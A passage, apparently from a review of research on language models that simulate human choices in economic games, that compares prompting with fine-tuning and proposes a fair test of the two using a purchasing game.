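The coin-flipping networks showed that training can sometimes do what no prompt can, but nobody has shown that prompts can't fix the simulation failures described here. Nearly all of Gao and colleagues' approaches failed on the 11–20 game, and Manning and Horton then matched the human data closely by combining prompts. Kang got better results by writing prompts for a different kind of model. In both cases, the earlier failure came more from how researchers were using prompts than from the limits of prompting.

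The training studies leave the same question open. Binz, Wang, Ma and their colleagues all compared a trained model with an untrained one that had a standard prompt. The trained models learned from thousands or millions of human answers, but the researchers didn't use those answers to find a better prompt for the untrained model. Manning and Horton did use human answers to choose prompts, but didn't train a model on the same answers.

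The two methods can also work together. In Gui and Toubia's pricing study, describing the experiment in the prompt still reduced the error after they had fine-tuned the model.

The purchasing game would allow a fair comparison of prompting and training. Researchers could use the human choices from Q00 and Q50 both to select a mixture of prompts for an open model and to train adapters for the same model. Both versions would then predict choices in the condition where only 5% of buyers were informed but people behaved as though 35% were. If the mixture of prompts reproduced this mistake, that would show that prompting can capture it without changing the weights. If only the trained model reproduced it, that would be some evidence that prompting is limited, though a wider search might still find a prompt that works.
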